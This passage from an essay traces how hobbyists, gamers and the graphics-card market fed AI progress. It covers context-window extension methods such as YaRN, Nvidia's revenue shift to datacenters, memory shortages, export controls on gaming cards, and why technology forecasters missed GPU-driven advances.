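For a window of 8,192 tokens, Meta used 32 of Nvidia's A100 datacenter chips and 64,000 training examples, or about half a billion tokens. Kaiokendev's samples contained at most about 5 million. He got a usable result with far fewer resources, but only Meta's experiments showed how well the method works and how far it can extend the window. His discovery probably didn't speed up the field by much, since Meta was about to publish anyway. Hobbyists clearly did make a difference in the improvements that followed.

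### From forum posts to YaRN

Squeezing every position by the same factor makes it harder for the model to determine which of two nearby words came first, because it shrinks the angle between them. In the fastest pair, a fourfold squeeze reduces the angle between neighboring words from 57 degrees to 14.

EleutherAI, a research group that started as an online chat community, traces the repairs on its blog. A Reddit post proposed squeezing the slow pairs more than the fast ones. This worked better than plain interpolation on a model with no extra training, but worse after training. Another Reddit post suggested adjusting the factor as the text grows, so that short conversations lose nothing. Another version, proposed as a change to a program on GitHub, corrected the weakness of the first.

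Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, combined most of these ideas. Two of the four had posted the earlier versions under the names bloc97 and emozilla, so here the forum users wrote the research paper themselves. The method counts how many full turns *r* each pair makes within the original window. For LLaMA, it leaves pairs with more than 32 turns alone and squeezes those with less than one turn by the full factor *s* = *L′*/*L*. In between, it mixes the two:

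$$\theta'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta}{s}+\gamma\,\theta,\qquad\gamma=\frac{r-1}{31}$$

A pair that makes 16.5 turns has a γ of 0.5. If the window becomes four times as long, the pair's speed falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its original value. The fastest pair still turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest stays within the 14 degrees seen in training.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. Larger scores concentrate the model's attention on fewer words, which helps when the text is longer. Peng and colleagues found the constant by trial and error on LLaMA models of several sizes. They report that YaRN needs a tenth of the training text and 40% of the training steps of earlier methods. They used it to extend the context window of Llama 2 models to 128,000 tokens.

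Companies took up this work within months of the posts. According to Peng and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 7B used the method that adjusts the factor as the text grows, and Meta's Code Llama used the one from the first Reddit post under a different name. YaRN has stayed in use longer. DeepSeek used it to extend V3's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and in 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 all used it. Most developers of closed models don't publish such details, so it isn't known how many of the leading models of 2026 use it.

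### Characters with their heads on

Something similar happened in image generation, where users' complaints reached NovelAI, a company that depended on their subscriptions. Its customers use AI to write stories and illustrate them, often in the style of Japanese animation. In 2022 NovelAI adapted Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, and had a problem with characters missing their heads or feet.

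The cause was the training data, which Stable Diffusion's developers had made square by keeping only the middle of any picture that wasn't. A portrait 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high loses 250 pixels at the top and 250 at the bottom, and a model trained on many such pictures learns to draw people cropped the same way. NovelAI's engineers sorted the pictures into buckets of similar shape and trained on one bucket at a time, so they had to cut off very little.

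Stability AI used the same approach in SDXL, its larger image model of 2023. The technical report calls sorting by shape "common practice" and cites NovelAI's article for it. Images in every SDXL bucket have close to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with sides in multiples of 64. A tall picture might be 768 × 1,344, or 98% of that total. The citation credits NovelAI with a practical improvement to the training process, while the design of the network came from elsewhere.

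### What the users depended on

All of these users needed existing models and research. GPT-3, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion each cost far more to train than a hobbyist could pay, and mainstream research had supplied the underlying methods. Kaiokendev, for example, credits the language-model researcher Ofir Press with the idea that models become too dependent on the positions used in training.

What users could discover also depended on how much of the model they could access. *AI Dungeon* players could change only the text they sent, so they discovered a way of writing prompts. Kaiokendev needed LLaMA's weights and code on his own computer. With them, he could keep costs low by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a typical table of weights has 5,120 rows and columns, or 26 million entries, while the add-on he chose has only 20,480 for that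 table. He also stored the main model at 4 bits per weight, which reduced it to about 6.5 gigabytes, small enough for the memory of a good gaming card.

Most of the players and forum users were unpaid, so nobody was responsible for checking a promising result or following it up. NovelAI was an exception because it had to keep its subscribers and pay its engineers.

It is also impossible to say how often this kind of tinkering works, because people remember the forum posts that led somewhere and forget the thousands of others whose tricks did nothing. Kaiokendev's model card is unusual in listing what failed. He had also tried random positions, shifted positions, two changes to the attention formula and a larger query size, but only the squeeze worked consistently. That one success in six is weak evidence about the average hobbyist, because it comes from a single person who was later proved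 right. Even the failure with random positions was uncertain, since another researcher had reported good results with them and kaiokendev wrote that he might have done it wrong.

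## What changes when AI becomes the bigger buyer of chips

Kaiokendev could adapt LLaMA at home because gamers had created a mass market for graphics cards with plenty of memory. Nvidia's datacenter sales are now about 13 times as large as its sales from gaming and everything else combined, and AI companies compete with gamers for memory.

### Nvidia's change of customers

Nvidia took in $1.51 billion from gaming and $199 million from datacenters in the fiscal year that began a few months after AlexNet's win, according to its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2016.

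Nvidia's datacenter revenue first passed its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 26, 2020, according to *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings* (Smith, 2020). The lead was narrow and owed a lot to Nvidia's recent purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Mellanox contributed 14% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter (NVIDIA, 2020), or about $540 million. If nearly all of that counted as datacenter revenue, gaming would still have been ahead without Mellanox.

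| Period | Gaming | Datacenter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarter, year to January 2014 | $0.38 billion | $0.05 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Quarter to July 2020 | $1.65 billion | $1.75 billion | $3.87 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | About $6 billion (estimate) | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion |

The last gaming figure is an estimate because Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately in 2026. It now combines gaming with workstations, cars, robots and some telecoms equipment in a category called Edge Computing, which brought in $8.2 billion. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* quotes the company as saying the new categories better reflect its "current and future growth drivers". A year earlier, gaming revenue was $4.3 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. That was 74% of what Nvidia now counts as Edge Computing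 for the same quarter. The same share of $8.2 billion gives about $6 billion, or 5% of the company's sales.

Nvidia's gaming revenue has grown about 16-fold since 2013, while its datacenter revenue has grown more than 2,000-fold. This also changes who pays for new designs. In the year to January 2014, Nvidia spent $1.34 billion on research and development. Gaming revenue was higher than that, and datacenter revenue was 15% of it. In the latest quarter, Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion, more than all of its Edge Computing revenue.

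Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Dearer memory, cards and consoles

Graphics cards, consoles and AI servers all need memory chips. Manufacturers have given servers priority because they are more profitable, which leaves less capacity for consumer products. Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2028, according to VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026).

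Nvidia's gaming cards became up to 30% more expensive in South Korea in August 2026, as Khullar (2026) reported in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*. The top model, the RTX 5090, passed $5,100 there, compared with an official US price of about $2,000. The report links the increases to higher chip manufacturing costs and to memory modules that cost $20 each. But the 16 modules in an RTX 5090 would cost $320 at that price, which is only a small part of the difference. Scarcity and demand from AI buyers probably explain more of it.

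The shortage also seems to have delayed cards with more memory. These cards use 3-gigabyte modules, which cost two to three times as much as the usual 2-gigabyte ones, according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*. Eight of the larger modules would give a card 24 gigabytes instead of 16. The card maker PC Partner expected shortages of entry-level cards to worsen in the second half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026).

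In December, *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) said that Nvidia was cutting its supply of gaming chips by 20% to 30% through January. The claim comes from a Chinese distributors' forum, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue, meanwhile, rose 42% over the year, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Higher prices could explain that increase even if gamers got fewer cards.

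Consoles used to get cheaper with age. Sony launched the PlayStation 4 at $400 in 2013 and sold a slimmer version for $300 three years later. The PlayStation 5 now costs $150 more than it did at launch in 2020, and the Xbox Series X costs $300 more, according to TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test'*. The article cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that memory makes up 23% to 42% of a console's component costs, compared with about 15% in the past.

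Such a rise in memory's share implies a large rise in cost. Suppose a console contained $60 of memory and $340 of other parts, making memory 15% of the total. If the other parts still cost $340, memory would cost $102 at a 23% share and $246 at a 42% share. The components together would cost between 10% and 47% more.

AI is only one cause of higher console prices. TechRadar's analysts also mention inflation, energy costs, US tariffs and a weak yen, and Sony and Microsoft have become less willing to sell consoles at a loss. Sales have fallen. Sony shipped 2.6 million PlayStation 5s in the quarter it reported in November 2026, down from 4 million a year earlier. US console sales had their weakest July since 2020, according to GamesRadar+'s *RAM shortage shoves PS5, Xbox, and Nintendo's US sales*.

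Nvidia could now keep developing new chips even if there were fewer gamers, which it could not have done in 2006. The higher prices matter more to students and hobbyists. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues recommended gaming cards partly because a card cost $200 to $500.

### AI-generated graphics

AI technology has also flowed back into games. In 2017 Nvidia put special circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores, into a datacenter chip. A year later it added them to its gaming cards, although games had little use for them. Nvidia created a use with Deep Learning Super Sampling (DLSS), in which a game draws pictures at low resolution and a neural network fills in the detail.

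The first version of DLSS needed separate training for each game. Since 2020, DLSS has used a general network that works from the current low-resolution frame, earlier frames and data on how objects have moved. Games that supported it that year included *Cyberpunk 2077* and *Death Stranding*, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Q2 2021 Earnings*. In 2025 Nvidia replaced the convolutional network in DLSS with a transformer.

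In one common DLSS setting, the game draws 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, a quarter of the roughly 8.3 million on a 4K screen (3,840 × 2,160), and a neural network supplies the rest. DLSS can also create whole pictures, and the 2025 version can add up to three for every one the game draws. When it adds all three, the game draws about 2.1 million of the 33.2 million pixels in four pictures, or one in sixteen, and neural networks produce the rest.

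The extra pictures make movement look smoother, but they don't make the game respond faster. If the game draws 30 pictures a second and the screen shows 120, the game still responds to button presses only 30 times a second.

DLSS gives gamers a reason to pay for the same circuits that AI developers want. In the 2000s, games and neural networks happened to need similar hardware, but Nvidia now designs gaming cards assuming that a neural network will produce much of the picture.

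### Why games are less likely to hide a hardware advance

AI chips now get far more attention than gaming cards did before 2012. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a public database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI builds it from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't publish exact sales. Epoch AI also tracks individual datacenters and finds that the computing capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

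The games market has also become too small to change the total much. Suppose AI companies bought every gaming product Nvidia sold in a quarter, and each dollar bought as much computation as a dollar spent on datacenter chips. Sales of $6 billion would add about 5.7% to Nvidia's $107.6 billion. When new capacity doubles every nine months, it grows by that much in

$$t=9\times\frac{\ln 1.057}{\ln 2}\approx 0.7\text{ months}$$

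or about three weeks. If gaming cards gave three times as much computation per dollar, the gain would still equal only about two months of growth. In 2012 a researcher who switched from CPUs to gaming cards could gain far more, because hardly anyone was making chips for neural networks.

This calculation covers only the amount of computation. A new chip could also make a different kind of program practical, which would not show up in Nvidia's sales figures. Forecasters also have less information about the games business than before, because Nvidia no longer reports it separately.

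### An opening for phone, car and headset chips

As datacenter chips fit today's networks more closely, they may suit other ideas less well. This is Hooker's hardware lottery again, but now AI companies are paying for the hardware. Datacenter chips work best when they can apply large matrix multiplications to many requests at once. But a phone has to serve one person on a few watts, a car's computer has to react within a fixed time, and a headset has to follow the wearer's head and hands with almost no delay.

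A learning method that branches a lot, or in which each step depends on the last, might therefore do better on one of these chips than on Nvidia's. Capsule networks had such a mismatch with GPUs, running very badly on them but tolerably on CPUs. Phone companies could also pay for the hardware. They sell more than a billion phones a year, so the cost of designing a new chip adds little to the price of each phone.

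There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Phone chips are becoming more like AI chips in one respect, because phone companies want their products to run today's neural networks. Apple has built circuits for these networks into iPhones since 2017. Outsiders also have much less freedom to program a phone's AI circuits than CUDA gives them on a graphics card. Cell had a mass market and was fast, but it was hard to program, and GPUs overtook it.

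A new method would also have to compete with networks that benefit from more than $100 billion of chip purchases a quarter, so it could be better in principle and still lose for years. The opportunity exists but is speculative, since nobody has yet shown a method that beats transformers on a phone or headset chip and fails on a GPU. If someone did, the surprise would probably be a new use for a chip that had been on sale for some time.

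### What a gaming card can still do

Gaming cards are still useful for running AI models, but their memory limits how large the models can be. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. A model with 40 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 20 gigabytes and leaves room for the conversation. Training takes far more memory, about 16 bytes per weight with a common method, because it also stores gradients and running averages of them, so the card can hold only about 2 billion weights.

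In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that leading AI capabilities reach home computers after 6 to 12 months. It measured how long models small enough to run on one top gaming card took to match the best scores on several benchmarks. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, in which case the delay in everyday use would be longer.

The estimate assumed that an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. By December 2026 one US seller was asking more than $6,200, according to Faisal. Even if the delay hasn't changed, running such a model at home now costs much more for anyone who doesn't already own the card.

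Many people own a suitable graphics card, and these cards matter most for experiments that need only one. Kaiokendev trained a small add-on for an existing model, and Rudin and colleagues used a single workstation GPU to teach a robot to walk. Such discoveries can still come from people who don't appear in any chip database.

Combining gamers' cards into a substitute for a datacenter is much harder. Suppose each card trains a copy of a network with 2 billion weights and sends its corrections to the others at 2 bytes per weight. Uploading those 4 gigabytes, or 32 billion bits, at 20 million bits a second takes about 27 minutes, which is too long to repeat after every training step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of machines train alone for about 500 steps before they combine their results. This makes slow connections tolerable, but a standard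 version still requires the whole network to fit on each group of machines.

Nvidia discourages companies from putting gaming cards in datacenters. Since 2017, the license for its gaming drivers has forbidden most such use, so companies that follow the license have to buy the more expensive datacenter products.

### Consoles and gaming cards under export control

Governments have also tried to separate games from strategic technology. In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on the PlayStation 2 because its fast image processing might help guide a missile. Exporters needed permission for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen. A console cost 39,800 yen, so the rule affected bulk shipments, but a traveller could take one abroad without permission. Sony still launched the console in North America and Europe that autumn.

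The United States controls gaming cards by their measured performance. Its rules of October 2023 use a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per number}$$

Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise numbers. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a license for export to China. Sellers of gaming cards above the limit could use a simpler procedure that involved notifying the government in advance, but Nvidia withdrew its RTX 4090 from China and designed a weaker version.

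| Card | Calculation | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D, for China | 588.4 × 8 | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D, for China | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2, for China | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Both Chinese versions with a plain "D" came in just under the limit. The RTX 5090 D lost 29% of its arithmetic speed by this measure but kept all its memory. The slower arithmetic mattered little for games, and less than it might seem for AI, because the speed of running a language model for one person depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The card has to read all the model's weights for each token it generates, so with a 20-gigabyte model, its bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second allows at most about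 90 tokens a second, whatever the chip's arithmetic speed.

In April 2025 the US government extended the license requirement to chips with fast memory. Its main target was the H20, a datacenter chip that Nvidia had designed for China with reduced arithmetic speed. A few months later Nvidia released the V2 card, whose memory runs at 1,344 gigabytes a second, below the reported limit of 1,400. At that speed, the same model can write at most about 67 tokens a second.

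In January 2026, the US Commerce Department relaxed its license rules for some datacenter chips and began to consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 nevertheless assumes no revenue from datacenter processors in China, according to secwatch.observer. The V2 card was still on sale in China in November 2026, when, Faisal reports, the card maker Colorful raised its price by nearly $500. This suggests that the limits still kept the full RTX 5090 out of the ordinary Chinese market.

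The limits are hard to enforce once a card has been sold. Chinese workshops have moved the processors from RTX 4090s onto new boards built for servers, some with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

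## Why forecasters miss progress that starts in another market

Export rules now treat fast gaming cards as strategic technology regardless of who buys them, but before 2012 AI forecasters had much less reason to look at them. The obstacles to noticing progress in other markets differed from case to case, and so do the remedies.

### Tracking the wrong quantity

In the 2000s, the obvious way to forecast computing power was to extend the CPU trend. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), written for the US Defense Department, illustrates trend extrapolation with a chart of CPU price and performance. A year earlier, Raina and colleagues had trained parts of a neural network up to 72 times as fast on a gaming card as on a CPU. The council does warn that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change.

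A simple model shows how a field can jump ahead of such a forecast. Suppose two technologies start out equally good for some purpose. The one that forecasters track improves by a factor *a* each year, and the other improves by a factor *b*. Someone who switches from the first to the second after *t* years gains a factor of

$$\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{t}$$

With the growth rates from Owens and colleagues, 1.4 for CPUs and 1.7 to 2.3 for graphics chips, the model gives these gains:

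| Years before the switch | Gain if *b* = 1.7 | Gain if *b* = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 2.2 times | 7.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 20 times |
| 8 | 4.7 times | 53 times |
| 10 | 7.0 times | 143 times |

Both technologies improve gradually in this model. The jump comes entirely from the delay in switching, so a later switch produces a larger jump. If everyone had moved to graphics chips as soon as they caught up with CPUs, growth would have been faster from then on, without a jump. The forecaster's error also keeps growing after the switch. Someone who extends the CPU trend for two more years after a switch in year six will be wrong by a factor of 4.7 to 53.

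The model starts when the two technologies are level, but graphics chips began far behind. If a graphics chip started with a fifth of a CPU's useful speed, it would need about three years to catch up at the higher growth rate and eight at the lower one.

The model also assumes that users get the full benefit of a faster chip. Owens and colleagues measured 53 GFLOPS on a GeForce 6800 Ultra, more than three times the theoretical peak of a fast Pentium 4. Yet when Steinkraus and colleagues trained their largest network on that card, training ran only about 1.5 times as fast as well-tuned code on a Pentium. The model also leaves out the work of rewriting programs. Because people switch to the faster chip at different times, the average for a whole field can rise smoothly even when the best result jumps.

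One remedy is to track the most computation that money can buy, whatever machine provides it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). As the National Research Council explains in a second report, his curve for computing runs along the top of a series of smaller curves for mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and by then another has taken over. A forecaster who extends the overall curve doesn't have to know which machine comes next. But the size of the jump depends on when AI researchers start using that machine, which the curve can't show.

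### Leaving the new use off the list

A forecaster who followed graphics chips still had to connect them with neural networks. In the introduction to their 2007 survey, Owens and colleagues gave numerical computing, physical simulation and data mining as examples of what people used the chips for. They did not mention neural networks there, although at least three groups had already run them on graphics cards. These were only examples, but Owens and colleagues knew the chips' uses very well.

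Like Dew and colleagues, the National Research Council argues that nobody can predict every use of a technology. The US military built the Global Positioning System for its own needs, and people now use it to find lost pets and play treasure-hunting games. The council sees the greatest potential for surprise when a technology crosses from one field to another, so it says forecasters should ask what else each technology could be used for.

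Asking which problems new technologies could solve produces too many answers. A thousand technologies and a thousand problems make a million pairs, nearly all of them useless. Starting from a single problem leaves only a thousand pairs to check. The council recommends a version of this called backcasting, in which forecasters imagine a future result and work out what would have to happen first. In 2005 they might have imagined someone training a network with 100 million weights in a few days. That would require a cheap machine that could multiply matrices quickly, and a gaming card would have been one of the best candidates.

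Many researchers in 2005 believed that plain neural networks with many layers learned poorly, so they had little reason to ask what it would take to train a much larger one.

### Needing several inputs at once

Hooker applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to computing, where a good idea can fail because a single ingredient is missing. The name comes from the first line of *Anna Karenina*, where Tolstoy writes that happy families are all alike, but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A happy marriage needs many things to go right, and it can fail if any one of them goes wrong.

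Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. No continuous line of work led from his designs to modern computers, and engineers had to rediscover several of his ideas in the 20th century. By then an outside market had supplied the parts they needed, because manufacturers were already making vacuum tubes for radio and radar.

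If an advance needs *n* inputs, and input *i* becomes available at time *T<sub>i</sub>*, the advance becomes possible at

$$T=\max(T_1,T_2,\ldots,T_n)$$

AlexNet was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, a combination researchers had developed by 1989. Graphics chips with floating-point arithmetic arrived in 2002, and CUDA made them much easier to program in 2007. A collection of more than a million labeled photographs was available by about 2010. These dates put *T* at 2010, two years before AlexNet won its contest. From 1989 to 2010, progress on the chips, the software and the photographs could not show up as a winning score.

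An advance can seem closer than it is when most of its inputs already exist. Suppose it needs four inputs, and each has an independent 80% chance of arriving within ten years. The probability that all four arrive in time is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

A missing input often limits progress without stopping it completely. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues set a record for reading handwritten digits with only 60,000 training images. Raina and colleagues had already made large networks much faster to train. Anyone watching only the scores in image-recognition contests would have missed both results. Tracking the inputs separately, including the time needed to train a network of a given size, would have revealed the change earlier.

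Progress is hard to forecast when its inputs come from different markets. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was trained on graphics chips using labeled photographs. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips, and many of the photographs were on the web because people had wanted to share them. A forecaster would have had to follow gaming hardware and online photo sharing, as well as research on neural networks.

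### Company secrecy

Everything described so far happened in public, but Google used the TPU for about a year before announcing it. For work that companies keep private, the National Research Council suggests looking for indirect evidence in patent filings, venture capital, trade magazines, industry conferences and interviews.

Patents are a weak substitute for disclosure. The council cites an estimate that companies use less than 2% of the patents they file. Patent offices also usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, which is longer than Google kept the TPU secret once it was in use.

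Some information that seems secret has been published in another language. The council warned that a system relying on English-language sources would miss opportunities. Such a system would also have missed the early Chinese press reports about the GPUs of DeepSeek's parent company.

### The low standing of games and hobbyists

People can also know about a technology without taking it seriously. Smith (2008), then chief technology officer of the US Army's office for simulation and training, argued in *Five Forces Driving Game Technology Adoption* that professionals had kept games out of their work because they saw them as toys. Meanwhile, the technology kept improving. By the time the stigma faded, games were already powerful, and they spread relatively fast in medicine, architecture and military training.

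In the step model, the stigma lengthens the delay and so makes the eventual jump larger. Smith's prices give an idea of its size. Specialized workstations cost $20,000 to $50,000, personal computers that could run game software cost $2,000 to $5,000, and consoles cost $200 to $500. An organization that had refused to consider games could cut its hardware costs to about a tenth by switching to personal computers, or to about a hundredth if consoles were good enough.

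Smith gives no direct evidence of the stigma, such as projects that managers rejected because they involved a game. Practical obstacles also caused part of the delay. He acknowledges that licensing made it hard to develop console software for anyone but consumers, and the older personal computers could not have done the work. The armed forces were also among the earliest and keenest users of game technology, so the stigma cannot have been equally strong everywhere.

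*10 technologies that exist because gamers demanded better* (Cabili, 2026) says the games industry still gets little credit compared with military research, universities and business software. But people can be slow to credit games for past advances and still notice new ones. Investors and governments, for example, now watch Nvidia very closely, whatever they think of games.

Researchers often have good reason to doubt hobbyists. The players who got GPT-3 to work through arithmetic step by step posted screenshots with no record of how many attempts had failed, so researchers had a reason beyond snobbery to ignore them.

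The choice of experts may add to the problem. According to the National Research Council, many government lists of technologies to watch came from workshops and surveys of Western, English-speaking experts, most of them over 40. The council suspected that younger researchers and entrepreneurs would name different technologies. It hoped to test this with data from Signtific, an online forecasting system that the Defense Department funded, but the results weren't detailed enough.

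### Whether anyone noticed

Several people noticed graphics chips early. Owens and colleagues wrote that the potential benefits, including growth much faster than that of CPUs, were "too large to ignore". When Nvidia's GeForce 8800 was new, the blog *Evolution Shift* predicted that graphics processors would speed up computing in general, just as people began to worry that Moore's law was ending. In 2009, Raina and colleagues wrote that the chips had "the potential to revolutionize" the use of deep unsupervised learning.

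None of this was hidden, so forecasters missed the progress in graphics chips mainly because they weren't looking at it. The National Research Council uses the term "communal ignorance" for what a group misses because its members share a viewpoint. Hooker describes something similar among machine-learning researchers, who reasonably treated hardware as fixed and worked around it because they had no influence over chip design. Owens and colleagues observed that a serious GPU project often needed experts in both computer graphics and the field that would use the results.

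But more attention alone would not have been enough. A forecaster who had read all three sources would have known that something important might happen but not what, because the people who noticed the chips expected different things from them. Owens and colleagues were thinking largely of scientific and technical computing. The blogger expected graphics chips and CPUs to merge. Raina and colleagues came closest, but they expected the breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data, and AlexNet learned from labeled photographs.

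Hindsight also makes the right warnings easier to find. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) notes that after Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, it was obvious that useful information had been available beforehand, mixed in with a great deal that was irrelevant or wrong. Years before 2001, both intelligence officials and the novelist Tom Clancy had considered the use of airliners as weapons. But according to the report, no forecasting system was in place to look for signs of it, such as students who wanted to learn how to take off but not how to land.

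Neural networks on graphics chips seem to be a similar case. Anyone could read about them from 2004 onward, but no forecaster had the job of checking each year how much faster they had become.

### What the National Research Council recommended

The two 2010 reports were meant to help the Defense Department avoid being surprised by new technology. The department expected some of the surprises to come from civilian products, and asked for particular attention to innovation driven by market demand. The council quotes the journalist John Markoff's term "inversion" for a pattern he described in 1996, in which advanced technology increasingly reached ordinary consumers first and later spread to large businesses and the military.

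The council therefore had the right general idea, and it named entertainment as one of the sectors where new uses of technology could be disruptive. But its examples were virtual reality and virtual goods, such as items that players buy inside a game. It paid more attention to games as forecasting tools, suggesting that analysts use online worlds with millions of players to study how societies might react to a shock.

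Instead of publishing a forecast every few years, the council wanted the government to run a system that never stops collecting evidence. Three of its proposals deal directly with the failures described above:

- **Keep rejected ideas.** Evidence that looks irrelevant today may matter once another input arrives, so the system should store every question and hypothesis. The council gives the example of someone waiting for energy storage to become cheap enough for electric cars. The system would keep that question active and raise an alert when the price reached the threshold.
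- **Don't wait for a consensus.** If one expert thinks a sign deserves a closer look, it should get one, even if the others disagree. Experts from different fields should examine it separately.
- **Combine experts with the public.** Experts may overlook a technology developed to solve a different problem. A large and varied group is more likely to include someone who knows about it, but will also suggest time travel and faster-than-light travel.

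These proposals are sensible, but the council could not show that they work. It had planned to use Signtific's output in its second report but found it "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The workshop participants who commented thought a better system was feasible, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a successful trial.

The council also argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it improves decisions, not only by its accuracy. That is reasonable for a planner, who may want to prepare for an unlikely disaster. But it makes forecasters hard to compare, because nobody can observe what the planner would have decided without the forecast.

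### What accuracy studies leave out

Researchers have checked old forecasts about technology, with fairly encouraging results. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates.

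Studies like these can score only the predictions that someone made, but the failures described here are mostly omissions. Suppose a forecaster names 20 technologies and 15 arrive on time, for an accuracy of 75%. If the same period brings ten major advances and only four were on the list, the forecaster has missed 60% of them. Only the second figure measures surprise, and calculating it requires a list of major advances compiled independently of the forecasts.

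The scores therefore support using numbers to predict when progress will happen once someone has found the right thing to count, but they don't show that forecasters are good at anticipating progress from other markets.

### Indicators and their false alarms

Forecasters could track price-performance for every kind of chip, including those not sold for AI. The National Research Council recommends this sort of measure as an early warning, along with changes in the rate of improvement. It would have worked early for graphics chips. In June 2005, seven years before AlexNet, an ATI card sustained about four times the theoretical peak speed of a Pentium 4.

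The same indicator would have produced a false alarm for Cell, the PlayStation 3's processor. On the Air Force's radar program, a PlayStation 3 did almost five times as much calculation per dollar as an ordinary server, but Cell never became important for AI. Early cars also show that a performance record can be misleading. In 1906 a steam-powered car set the land speed record at 127 miles per hour, but gasoline engines still took over the market.

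Sudden acceleration is also unreliable evidence if it rests on a few products. Between June 2005 and October 2006, GFLOPS per dollar on ATI's cards grew about threefold a year. That is well above the long-run averages, but it compares just two cards. Nvidia's GeForce 7800 GTX likewise had more than three times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor. New chips arrive in generations, so a short series can easily look like the start of dramatically faster progress.

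Performance on the task itself is a stricter indicator. The National Research Council distinguishes between a quantity to follow and a "signpost", a specific future event that would justify action. Its example is a commercial battery that beats gasoline on price, energy per kilogram and energy per litre. For neural networks, a signpost might have been a gaming card that trains a network ten times as fast as a CPU running well-tuned code.

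| Possible warning | When graphics chips met it | Years before AlexNet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the peak speed of a CPU | 2005 | 7 | Cell also looked promising |
| A way to program the chip in ordinary code | 2004 (Brook) or 2007 (CUDA) | 8 or 5 | Many programming tools find few users |
| Ten times as fast at training, against tuned code | 2009 | 3 | Someone has to run the test |

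The results from 2005 and 2006 would not have triggered the last warning, but those of Raina and colleagues would have. The warning would then have come three years ahead instead of seven, but with much stronger evidence that the chips were useful for AI. However, the threshold of ten is easy to choose in hindsight. A threshold of three, with a comparison against ordinary code, would have triggered the warning in 2005.

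The two kinds of indicator work best together. Price-performance is easy to track and can produce a list of chips worth testing, and a test on a real network can then remove most of the false alarms. Forecasters have to repeat the test because a type of chip that fails one year may pass a few years later, as graphics chips did.

Hobbyists' code and posts are useful for spotting new techniques, but they far outnumber chips. Suppose hobbyists publish 10,000 tricks a year and ten of them matter. A filter that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce eight useful alerts and about 200 false alarms. Only one alert in 26 is useful, even though the filter classifies about 98% of the tricks correctly.

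Whether that is acceptable depends on how long checking takes. If someone can test each trick in an hour, going through the whole list takes about five working weeks, which is well worth it for eight real discoveries. Language models can now do much of the reading and some of the testing, which reduces the work further. Unusual chips take far longer to investigate. If a programmer needs six months to get a neural network running well on each one, testing 20 chips takes ten years of work.

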